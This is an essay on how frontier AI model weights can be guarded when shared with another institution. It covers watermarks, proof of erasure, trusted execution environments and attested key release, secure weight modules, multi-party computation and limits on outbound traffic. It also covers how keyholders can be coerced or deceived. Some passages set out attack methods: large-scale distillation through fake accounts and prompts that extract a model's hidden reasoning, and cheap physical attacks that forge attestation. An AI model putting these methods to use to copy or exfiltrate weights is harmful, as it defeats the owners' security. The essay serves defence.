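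A thief might train the model further before releasing it, changing each weight at random by, say, an amount typically 100 times larger than d. Random changes mostly cancel when added up, so the total noise would be about √1,000,000 × 100d, or 100,000d. The fingerprint would still be ten times stronger than this noise. Any other recipient's pattern would give a total no larger than the noise.

Recipients can find some of the marks by comparing their copies. Two recipients would find the half of the marked weights whose signs differ between their copies, and could scramble those, but the other half would still identify both of them. Ten recipients working together would find nearly all the marks, so a company that supplies many institutions needs a scheme that better withstands such comparisons.

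A fingerprint shows which institution's copy leaked, though not who in the institution took it. It is also useless against a foreign government that keeps the stolen model to itself, since the company never gets to examine the file. After the Mistral leak, Mistral's chief executive said the copy was watermarked, but he did not say whether the watermark was how the company traced it.

If the two institutions distrust each other, the recipient also has to worry about being framed, because the company knows the recipient's pattern and could leak a copy that carries it. The recipient could guard against this by adding a second, secret pattern after decrypting the weights and leaving a hash of that pattern with an outsider. A leaked file with both patterns must have come from the recipient's side. If it has only the company's pattern, it was copied before the recipient added its own. Each marked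 version has a different hash, so the people checking the transfer would have to record each one.

### A copy and a promise to delete

Computers transfer a file by copying it to the new machine, and the original remains until someone deletes it. After a transfer of weights, both institutions therefore have the model until the sender keeps its promise to delete its copy. By contrast, when the United States removed its last nuclear bombs from Greece in 2001, the empty vault showed that they were gone.

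Deleting a file may also leave its data on the drive, because an ordinary delete command removes only the file's entry from the drive's index. The data stays until something overwrites it. On solid-state drives, even overwriting may miss fragments, because these drives keep spare blocks that the computer can't reach directly. Shredding the drive avoids both problems. Destroying the data key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, but it doesn't affect unencrypted copies on the machines that have been running the model.

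Cryptographers have designed a test called a proof of secure erasure, in which a device has to show that it has wiped its own memory. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a simple version:

1. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory.
2. The device stores the random data, which leaves no room for the old contents.
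3. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and times each reply.
4. The verifier accepts the proof if every block is correct and every reply arrived fast enough.

A device that secretly kept a tenth of its old contents would lack a tenth of the random data. It would have a 90 percent chance of passing one query, but only a 0.9^71 chance, or about 1 in 1,800, of passing 71. The time limit is meant to stop the device from storing the random data on a second machine and fetching each block when queried. Earlier versions of the test assumed that the device could not communicate with other machines, which required jamming its signals or putting it in a shielded cage.

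The test was designed for cheap connected devices that might be infected with malware. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tried seven versions on three small processors, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. The tests were feasible, though they could take several seconds on the slower devices. A terabyte is more than two million times larger than 440 kilobytes, but a fast data-centre line could deliver that much random data in minutes, so size is not the main obstacle.

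Timing is harder because a solid-state drive takes roughly 100 microseconds to find a block, long enough for light to travel to a building 15 kilometres away and back. An inspector who allows for that delay might also give the host time to fetch the answer from a faster machine nearby. The inspector would probably need to disconnect the server from the network first.

Even a perfect proof covers only the device that produced it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on deleting training data from AI systems, likewise notes that removing records from one store does not show that they are gone from backups, caches and other copies. An inspector could get a valid proof from every server in a building and still not know whether a drive in somebody's desk holds a copy of the weights.

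A promise to delete the weights is still worth having, because an institution that breaks it risks a lawsuit and the loss of future models, and any employee who knows about the secret copy could report it. OpenAI kept its original when Los Alamos received a copy of o3, so the promise that matters there would be the laboratory's promise to erase its copy once it has finished with the model.

### Taking the abilities without the weights

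A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines distillation as training a second model on the outputs of the first so that it learns to replicate the first model's knowledge and capabilities. The company sends the stronger model, the teacher, many questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers, tests it, and writes more questions in areas where the student is still weak. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

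In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" since 2024, in a joint advisory quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write, from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

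According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fake accounts, resellers that stripped out identifying details, and software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because the hidden reasoning is especially useful for training. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

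None of the custody measures for weights would have stopped this. A billion tokens of English text take up about 4 gigabytes, 1/250 the size of a terabyte of weights, and they leave through the same channel as answers to paying customers. If a competitor can get most of a model's value that way, a sceptic could reasonably question the need for sealed drives and two couriers.

But distillation is a worse way to get a model than stealing it. The resulting model only approximates the original, and its maker still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo quoted by ASIS International that foreign products made this way "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", which is a much weaker claim than saying they match the original. The owner can also watch for distillation and close the accounts used for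 it. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so unreleased models and models that run only on classified networks are much less exposed.

The receiving institution can distil the model more easily than outsiders can. On its own computers there are no suspicious accounts for the owner to close, and no limits on use unless the transfer agreement and the hardware impose them. If a laboratory's copy produced 100,000 tokens a second, it would generate more than 8 billion in a day, roughly the amount that the companies in the advisory needed millions of exchanges to collect. The laboratory could train its own model on these answers even if sealed hardware kept it from seeing the weights. An owner worried about distillation needs a cap on output or the right to inspect the logs, as well as controls on access to the weights.

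### How long the weights are worth guarding

Competitors also catch up quickly by other means, which limits how long any set of weights stays valuable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared each open model, meaning one that anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

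Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly put the lag at about four months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity, one of the fields where a leak could do the most harm. Moonshot is among the companies accused of distillation, so the gap might be wider if American companies could prevent distillation.

On these figures, stealing the weights of the best public model gives a thief a head start of roughly three to seven months over people who wait for a free equivalent. The AI Frontiers commentary contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a country's position. Open models had probably caught up with o3 by the end of 2025, only months after the briefcases arrived at Los Alamos. A sceptic could conclude that nuclear-grade custody is an expensive way to protect weights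 that will soon have a free equivalent.

The short lifetime also makes custody easier, because the locks only have to hold for months. A thief who sends out a terabyte at 1 megabit per second to avoid notice needs about 93 days, which is also Raschka's figure for the overall gap. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download an equally good model by the time the theft is complete. Slowing a thief down may therefore be nearly as good as stopping the theft.

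Some weights stay valuable for longer. Raschka counted only public models and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so stealing an unreleased model could give a bigger lead. A few months can also matter a lot if the model finds security flaws faster than defenders can fix them. And if a weapons laboratory trained a model further on classified data, the weights could reveal secrets that remain sensitive for decades, long after the model was obsolete.

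### Leaving the weights where they are

The simplest way to avoid these problems is not to transfer the weights at all. The owner runs the model on its own machines and gives the government an account. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out levels of access for outside experts who test models. At the lowest level, the experts can only ask questions and read the answers. At the next, they get a limited view of the model's internal workings, and at the highest, full access to the weights, design and training data. Hurel and colleagues did not write the framework for governments, but an agency that wants to use a model rather than study it could do most of its work at the lowest level.

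Under this arrangement, nobody transports a drive or has to prove that they deleted a copy. One fewer institution holds the weights, and the owner can watch for distillation. Outside access still carries risks, and Hurel and colleagues include among them the reconstruction of a model's capabilities and the theft of login details. But the owner can cancel a stolen login, which it can't do with stolen weights.

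This arrangement has drawbacks for the government. The government's questions go to the company's machines, and a weapons designer's questions may be as secret as the answers. Classified networks usually have no connection to such machines. The company could also change the model without warning or cut off the government's access.

A government's worry about being cut off from a model is realistic. The Hoover Institution summarises a dispute in which the US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful use", while the company insisted on limits in the contract. StationLM, in notes on an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, lists the satellite service Starlink as a comparable case of a private contractor with a kill switch over military technology. A government that depends on a model during a war will not want the company's lawyers or chief executive to decide whether the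 model keeps working.

Moving the weights to the government's own machines reverses the problem, because the company can't cut the government off even if it has good reason to. A dual key with permissions that expire every week is a compromise, but a sceptic could object that it has the faults of both arrangements, since the company can still end the government's access by refusing to renew and there is a second copy to guard. If the government can accept that risk of losing access, it could use an account on the company's machines instead and avoid creating the second copy.

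For some users the trouble would be worth it. With a copy on site, a laboratory's questions never leave the building, and the model keeps working when the outside connection fails. If the company refuses to renew the permission, the laboratory has until the end of the week to argue, find a replacement or finish the job. If the laboratory used the model through an account instead, the company could cut off access in seconds.

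## Can weights stay protected while a model is running?

A permission that expires weekly restrains a laboratory only if its staff can't copy the weights before it expires. A split key protects the weights in transit, but the laboratory has to decrypt them to use the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that running a model consists largely of multiplying its inputs by its weights, so the hardware needs full access to both. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it could not yet handle large models.

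In practice, some hardware has to hold readable weights while the model is running, and their safety depends on whether the people around that hardware can access them.

### Shielding the weights from administrators

On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The processor encrypts this area's memory with keys that the operating system never receives, and disables the debugging tools that engineers use to inspect running programs. Current versions from Intel and AMD shield a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), so a company can run its existing software almost unchanged.

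The company also needs to check remotely that its software is running in such an area. Attestation provides signed evidence of this. As *πCreds* (2026) explains, the manufacturer embeds a signing key in each device. The device uses this key to sign a measurement (essentially a hash) of the software it has loaded. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificates can then check that a genuine chip made the signature and that the measurement matches the software they expected.

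Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the party that runs the chip from those that secure it and control the data. After a transfer, the laboratory would run the chips, the chip manufacturers would secure them, and the company would control the weights. The company would depend less on the laboratory's administrators and more on the manufacturers, because anyone with a manufacturer's master signing keys could make a fake chip look genuine.

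Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the shielded area has to include them. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely available GPU that could be shielded this way. It encrypts traffic to and from the main processor but, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), leaves the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, and data has to pass between them constantly. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both the memory and the links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights on these chips as protected the entire time they are in use.

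There is no public report that OpenAI and Los Alamos used a TEE for o3. Even if they did, the laboratory's copy would not have had the Blackwell protections, because Venado's accelerators are from the H100's generation.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) slow many language models only slightly. According to *πCreds*, most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. The system moves the weights once, when the model loads, and after that it mainly moves prompts and responses.

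### Releasing the key to an approved machine

Attested key release means handing over a decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches an agreed policy. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a reference design for companies that want to run a model on someone else's hardware. With a laboratory as the host, it would work like this:

1. The company builds and signs an image, which contains all the software that will run inside the virtual machine. It encrypts the weights and writes the policy for releasing the key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key management system at the laboratory.
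2. The laboratory prepares the server, assigns GPUs to the virtual machine, switches them to confidential mode and launches the company's image.
3. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a random number that it will never use again. Software inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPUs, together with the measurements, and ties all of it to that number.
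4. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state.
5. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

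The random number in step 3 stops the laboratory from using a different machine to replay recorded evidence of an approved launch.

The company therefore chooses the software and the laboratory chooses the server, but the key is released only when that software runs on that server. The weak point is the location of the key management system. If the laboratory's staff could read the key directly from it, they could bypass attestation. For a transfer between institutions, the key should be in a hardware security module (HSM) that neither side can open, and its release should follow the split described earlier.

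Suppliers are starting to build for this kind of customer. In a post on Microsoft's security blog, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Lahiri (2026) argues that organisations need new ways to verify machines before releasing sensitive data, credentials and models to them.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for agreeing on and checking such policies. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that the standard "protects the model from the customer", while existing products protect the customer from the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The standard is an early version, with a draft specification, a software kit and 91 public tests.

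Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign it. The broker accepts only manifests it already has on record, because otherwise a thief could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it as genuine.

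The requesting machine also creates a temporary public key and includes it in its attestation. The broker encrypts the model key to that public key, so someone who forwards acceptable evidence from another machine can't read the reply.

Permission has to be renewed on a schedule, the closest feature to the expiring permission suggested earlier. If a renewal fails, the software must stop serving the model and wipe its key. Siddique warns that a deployment needs a suitable clock for this. A laboratory that could stop the clock could keep its permission indefinitely. Siddique also warns that changing a status in the software does not prove the key has gone from memory.

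He also says that approved software isn't necessarily safe. If the approved image contains a function that exports the weights, the attestation will be valid and the function will still work. The host has a similar concern, and a weapons laboratory may refuse to type classified questions into a virtual machine that its own security staff can't inspect. Joint signing helps only if the laboratory's experts can first inspect the source code and confirm that the image was built from it. Reproducible builds, in which separate builds of the same code produce identical files, make that confirmation possible. OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files.

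The public demonstration does not prove everything claimed for the design. Pogorelec notes that it runs in one ordinary program with a placeholder key and artificial attestation evidence, and that the tests skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in the Azure and Google clouds. These trials are evidence that the protocol works on real chips, but they don't show whether it would withstand a hostile host, since Microsoft and Google had no reason to try to defeat it.

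### Several keyholders for one policy

As OPAQUE describes the standard, the builder and the custodian each provide a signature. If one employee at each institution controls the signing key, two people could approve a version of the software that copies out the weights. A system closer to a permissive action link (PAL) would split the keys used to sign the policy in the same way as the data key. Each institution would divide its signing key among three keyholders, any two of whom could produce its signature without bringing their shares together. The broker would then act only on a policy approved by four people, two from each institution.

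The policy the custodians approve could name the software image, the individual chips allowed to run it, how much text the model may produce each day, and when permission ends. Unlike a permissive action link (PAL) on a nuclear weapon, this lock would keep limiting how the host uses the model after it opened, and would close again automatically. Moving the model to another machine would also require a new request, which briefcase locks can't enforce.

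Weekly renewals would need 208 approvals a year if four people signed each one. The keyholders could instead meet once a quarter, as the custodians of the internet's root key do, and sign 13 renewals each time. The company would have to keep those renewals and send one each week, because if it handed over all 13 at once, it could not withdraw its consent for three months.

Updates are more awkward because any change to the software changes its measurement. Even if an update fixed a serious security flaw, the laboratory would have to keep running the flawed version or switch off the model until four keyholders had approved the new one. An emergency procedure with fewer approvals would be quicker, but it would also be the obvious choice for somebody who wanted a bad version approved.

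All of this assumes that the attestation is true. If someone can forge it, the host's machine may not enforce the policy that the four keyholders approved, even if all of them were honest and careful.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke TEEs on servers with Intel and AMD processors. All three required physical access to the server, and none was expensive. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the earlier two, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says their device cost less than 50 euros. These two attacks affected DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which followed in late October, also worked with its successor, DDR5, and so reached the latest Intel and AMD TEEs, according to SecurityWeek.

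| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Up to about $1,000 | Data protected by Intel's older SGX system, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Under €50 | Protected memory, which the researchers could read and alter |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from current systems, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation |

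The loss of attestation keys matters most for a transfer because someone who has one can produce signed evidence for a machine with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team forged evidence with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The attack took about 15 minutes. *πCreds* concludes that extracting attestation keys in this way "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". GPUs have the same problem because Nvidia's system relies on the main processor's TEE.

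OPAQUE's manifest can't detect a stolen signing key, which Pogorelec calls a sharp limit, because a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has taken it out. The broker would accept the forged evidence and send the key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to stop physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the new research did not change that position, and lists three recent generations of server processor to which it applies. SecurityWeek reported that after Battering RAM, Intel pointed to a feature of some processors that adds protection and urged customers to guard their machines, while the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel also mentioned a separate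 physical attack that the security company Fortanix had disclosed to it.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who rent computers from a large cloud provider. The provider guards the building and would lose much business if its technicians were caught attacking customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential computing services as essentially collaborations between chip makers and cloud operators. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns "data center execution assurance", meaning evidence that a virtual machine is running in a particular data centre. Such evidence is reassuring if the customer trusts the people who run that data centre.

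In a transfer of weights, the party that guards the building is also the party the hardware protection is supposed to restrain. A laboratory can take a server apart in its own workshop, with its own electronics experts and no time limit. Some cryptocurrency networks face the same problem because they let anyone join with a TEE on their own hardware. The TEE.fail researchers demonstrated their attack on test versions of two such systems.

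A policy that accepts any genuine chip of an approved type is especially risky, because the laboratory could buy a spare server and extract its attestation key. If the policy listed individual chips instead, an attacker would have to open one of the servers that run the model. The company could then keep those servers in a locked cage with alarms and seals, and station its own custodian beside it. Weekly inspections would be far too infrequent to stop an attack that takes 15 minutes.

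RAND's conditions for its top two security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, include a trusted execution environment (TEE) protected against physical attacks, a key that the TEE generates and stores, and software audited and signed in advance. The makers of current server chips acknowledge that their chips don't meet the first condition, so the physical security of the room has to provide the missing protection.

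TEEs are still worth using. They stop an administrator from taking the weights through software commands, and they make theft harder for a remote hacker. An insider would have to open a machine, which is more deliberate and visible. But TEEs, like the first PALs in Wiesner's judgment, are better at deterring misuse than at preventing seizure.

### A sealed device for the weights

A secure weight module is a proposed tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model without ever letting the weights out. It would be the counterpart of the later bombs that ruin themselves when someone interferes with the lock. *AI Security Priorities* contrasts the module with TEEs, which depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if compromised.

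The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so it would have no command for copying the weights. It would store them in a part of memory that the hardware allows to be written only once. A separate part would hold the questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways would connect the two parts and prevent weights from crossing into the second. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations, and sensors would trigger erasure of its secrets if someone tried to open it. Because the module would do so little, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its critical protections work, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

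Hardware security modules (HSMs) already protect keys while they are in use, but they contain fairly simple circuits. A secure weight module would have to fit the computing power of a full GPU inside its enclosure and remove the heat, roughly a kilowatt for a current high-end chip, without leaving an opening that an attacker could use. A terabyte model would need several modules, and the links between them would have to be as secure as the modules.

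Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, according to *AI Security Priorities*. Work begun in early 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. That estimate covers only the tamper resistance, and the complete module is likely several years from production. The existing American standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Designers would aim to keep the loss of speed below 10 percent.

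The hardest unsolved problem may be that someone who asks a model enough questions can train an imitation on its answers, even if the module never releases a weight. The designers could return only the few most likely next words without exact probabilities, add a little random noise, or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations an HSM can perform without revealing its keys, but no equivalent body of work exists for running AI models.

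Somebody must also generate and replace the keys that identify genuine modules. For today's TEEs, the manufacturer does this by default. If a module held a model shared by two governments, each would want to be sure the other could not order the manufacturer to certify a fake module. A device with a narrow set of built-in operations also might not suit the models of 2030, whose designs nobody knows yet. General-purpose GPUs avoid that risk but are harder to secure.

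I would not want these difficulties to obscure how well the module would suit the task. 

If such a module worked, a host could own the building, the power supply and the guards and still be unable to copy the model, much as a modern permissive action link keeps someone who has a bomb from detonating it without the code. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that these modules could also support agreements among several states, because each could verify where a model was and who could use it.

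### Weights that nobody holds whole

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that removes the need to trust any single piece of hardware. The company and the laboratory can each hold one share of every weight and run the model together, without either ever having the complete set.

Suppose a weight is 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 17, as in the earlier examples. The company's computer holds 12 and the laboratory's holds 10, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each computer multiplies its own number by 3. The company's computer gets 36, or 2 modulo 17, and the laboratory's gets 30, or 13 modulo 17. The results add up to 15, the same as 5 × 3.

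A real model has many layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. If both computers could see enough of these intermediate numbers, they could solve for the weights. So the inputs have to be split as well, and multiplying two split numbers takes more work.

A method that Donald Beaver published in 1991 uses random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose these are a = 2 and b = 7, with their product c = 14, and that each computer holds only a share of each. The computers reveal the weight minus a, which is 3, and the input minus b, which is −4, or 13 modulo 17. Because a and b are random and the computers use them only once, these differences give nothing away. The product is then:

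c + 3b + 13a + (3 × 13) = 14 + 21 + 26 + 39 = 100

Dividing 100 by 17 leaves 15, as before. Each computer can calculate its part of this from its own shares.

The computation is slow because the computers have to exchange messages at every layer, and operations other than addition and multiplication, such as finding the larger of two numbers, need many more messages. In 2023 Dong and colleagues reported that their system PUMA, which uses three computers, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. SIGMA, a later system by Gupta and colleagues that uses GPUs and prepares much of the work beforehand, took about 40 seconds per token with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 500-word answer of about 670 tokens would take more than seven hours. An ordinary GPU can produce perhaps 50 tokens a second from a model of that size, about 2,000 times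 faster.

Later systems may well have narrowed the gap, but frontier models are far larger than these. For now the method seems better suited to a small model, or to a few very sensitive calculations, than to a laboratory's daily work.

Splitting the weights between the company's computer and the laboratory's server would create a true dual key. Both institutions would have to take part in every answer, and anyone who opened the laboratory's server would find only random numbers. But the two computers would need a fast, constant connection, which a classified network usually won't allow. The company could instead put its computer inside the laboratory, but would then have to guard it against the host. The company could also stop the model at any time by switching its computer off, just as it could close an account.

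### Limiting how fast data can leave

A cap on outbound traffic still slows a thief who can read the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, but it did not publish the rates. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even someone who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

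A limit can't be lower than the traffic that users legitimately need. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 400,000 bytes a second, and a cap at exactly this rate gives:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per second = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

A thief would need the whole connection to take the weights in 29 days, though, and every user would notice that the answers had stopped. If the thief could use only a twentieth of it unnoticed, the theft would take about 580 days. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut that to about 290 days, which is still longer than the three to seven months that open models take to catch up. But a thief with access to ten sites could take a tenth of the compressed file from each and finish in about 29 days.

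An approved transfer needs an exception to the cap. Without one, the transfer would take a month, and customers would receive nothing during that time. The hours when the cap is lifted would be the best time for an insider to copy the weights.

The exception should therefore be as narrow as possible. Two people could approve an allowance that covers the size of one encrypted file, applies to one destination, and expires once the file is sent. The allowance would be too small for an engineer to send a second copy through the same channel. If only the HSM that encrypts the weights could use the channel, the engineer also could not substitute a readable file.

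The laboratory at the destination runs the network, so a limit set there protects against foreign hackers and dishonest employees, but the laboratory's managers could raise it. The company could instead build the limit into the software image. Changing the limit would then change the image's measurement, and the broker would refuse to release the key. A built-in limit would also slow any attempt to train an imitation on the model's answers. It would not stop someone who had opened the server and forged its attestation, because that person could decrypt the weights on another machine and carry them out on a drive.

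## Will keyholders stay honest, independent and available?

Forging a server's attestation takes skill and electronics equipment, so an attacker may find it easier to target the keyholders. A keyholder can take a bribe, give in to a threat, approve something they have misunderstood, or lose their share of the key.

### Two locks on the Folkestone train

In the 1850s the South Eastern Railway carried gold bound for Paris from London to Folkestone in steel safes with two locks each. Railway officials in London and Folkestone kept the keys, and the company made sure that nobody could hold both at once. William Pierce, whom the railway had dismissed for gambling, and Edward Agar, a professional thief, spent about a year getting copies of the keys.

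The thieves got their first chance in July 1854, when a steamship captain lost a key and the railway sent the safes back to their maker for reconditioned locks and new keys. William Tester, the clerk who handled the correspondence, joined the plot and smuggled the new keys out to a beer house near London Bridge, where Agar pressed them into wax. But Tester was so nervous that he had brought two copies of the same key, so the thieves still needed the other one.

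Agar then sent himself £200 in gold coins by rail, collected the box at Folkestone, and saw where the superintendent kept the safe key. The next weekend, the staff went out to meet the boat from Boulogne and left the office unlocked. Pierce took the key from its cupboard, Agar made an impression of it, and they put it back.

James Burgess, a guard on the train, let Agar travel with the safes seven or eight times to file the copied keys until they turned smoothly. On 15 May 1855 the thieves took 102 kilograms of gold and left lead shot in its place. They needed only one of their two keys that night because the staff had fastened only one lock, which a railway employee later said was usual. Like the NSA's server racks, the safes were not locked as they were supposed to be.

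The railway suspected neither insider. Burgess had 14 years of service, and Tester had made sure that colleagues saw him at the office while the train was still running. The plot came out only after Pierce kept money that Agar had meant for his former girlfriend, and she told the governor of Newgate Prison what she knew.

The railway was right to change the locks after losing a key, but it let one clerk handle the replacements. A company replacing a lost share of a data key could make the same mistake if it treats the job as routine office work. The new shares need the same witnesses and separation as the first set.

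### Threatening both keyholders

In November 1983 six robbers got into the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport with the help of one of its guards. They poured petrol over the two guards who between them could open the vault, and threatened to set them alight. The robbers left with gold, diamonds and cash worth £26 million.

In December 2004, men posing as police officers went to the homes of two Northern Bank officials and took members of their families hostage. The next day, the officials went to work at the bank's Belfast headquarters as usual. That evening they helped the gang load banknotes into a van, which made two trips and carried away £26.5 million.

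Splitting access between two people does little against a gang that can threaten both. In each of these cases the two keyholders worked in the same building, so the robbers had only one workplace to study. If a transfer of weights needs four keyholders, two from each institution and each in a different city, a gang has to threaten four people at once without anybody raising the alarm.

A waiting period would also help. The hardware security module (HSM) that rebuilds the data key could wait three days after the last approval, and any keyholder could cancel during that time. A gang would then have to hold everyone for three days, while the Northern Bank gang controlled its victims for about a day. The keyholders' devices could also accept a second PIN that appears to work but secretly raises an alarm, though someone whose child is a hostage may not dare to use it.

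Northern Bank recalled its notes and issued new ones, which made part of the haul worthless. A company whose keyholders are forced to release its weights has no such remedy, so it needs a delay before the release.

### Approving what the screen shows

Cryptocurrency exchanges have tested shared approval harder than anyone else in recent years, because a thief who gets the required signatures can take the money within minutes. Many exchanges keep their reserves in multi-signature wallets, which pay out only after several people have signed with separate keys. The exchange Bybit required three signatures for its main offline wallet. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the wallet had six possible signers, presumably all Bybit staff.

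On 21 February 2025 three of them signed away about $1.4 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed how it happened:

1. The attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the website that Bybit's signers used to review transactions.
2. They altered the website's code. It went on working normally for other customers.
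3. When a Bybit signer started an ordinary transfer, the altered code replaced it with a different instruction just before the signer's key signed it.
4. The code then put the original details back, so that the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. With three signatures collected, the attackers submitted the instruction. It moved no money itself, but it replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of their own, and they used that to empty it.

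The altered code had been in place since 19 February, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. The money left within about two and a half minutes (13 blocks on Ethereum, the network that recorded the transactions). The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

A careful signer might have caught the swap on the separate device that held their key. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on that device. Rivas and colleagues also say the signers signed blindly, but their account helps explain why. The clearest sign of trouble was a field that read 1 instead of 0, next to a long string that no human could read, and Bybit had sent a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

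Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists similar breaches in the previous year at WazirX, which lost $230 million, and Radiant Capital, which lost $50 million.

The three Bybit signers appear to have been honest, and the attackers did not steal their keys. But all three relied on the same website, so together they provided little more protection than one of them would have. An approval adds protection only to the extent that the approver can verify the request independently. If the four keyholders in a transfer all read the request on one web page run by the company, anyone who alters that page can get four valid approvals to send the data key to the wrong machine.

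Bybit's wallet could carry out almost any instruction, which made its requests hard to display. Rivas and colleagues think a simpler wallet that allowed only the few operations Bybit needed might have prevented the theft, because its requests would have been readable. They also suggest a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. A device for releasing weights could be simpler still, accepting only one kind of request and showing the model, the machine and the end date in words on its own screen.

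The machine's identity is harder to show, because its measurement is a hash, typically 64 characters long. People tend to check only the first and last few characters. If keyholders compare only eight, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts to produce a false measurement that matches, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. It would be safer for each keyholder to get the expected hash by another route, such as from the pair who inspected the machine, and load it into the device, which can then compare all 64 characters.

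### Old approvals and automatic ones

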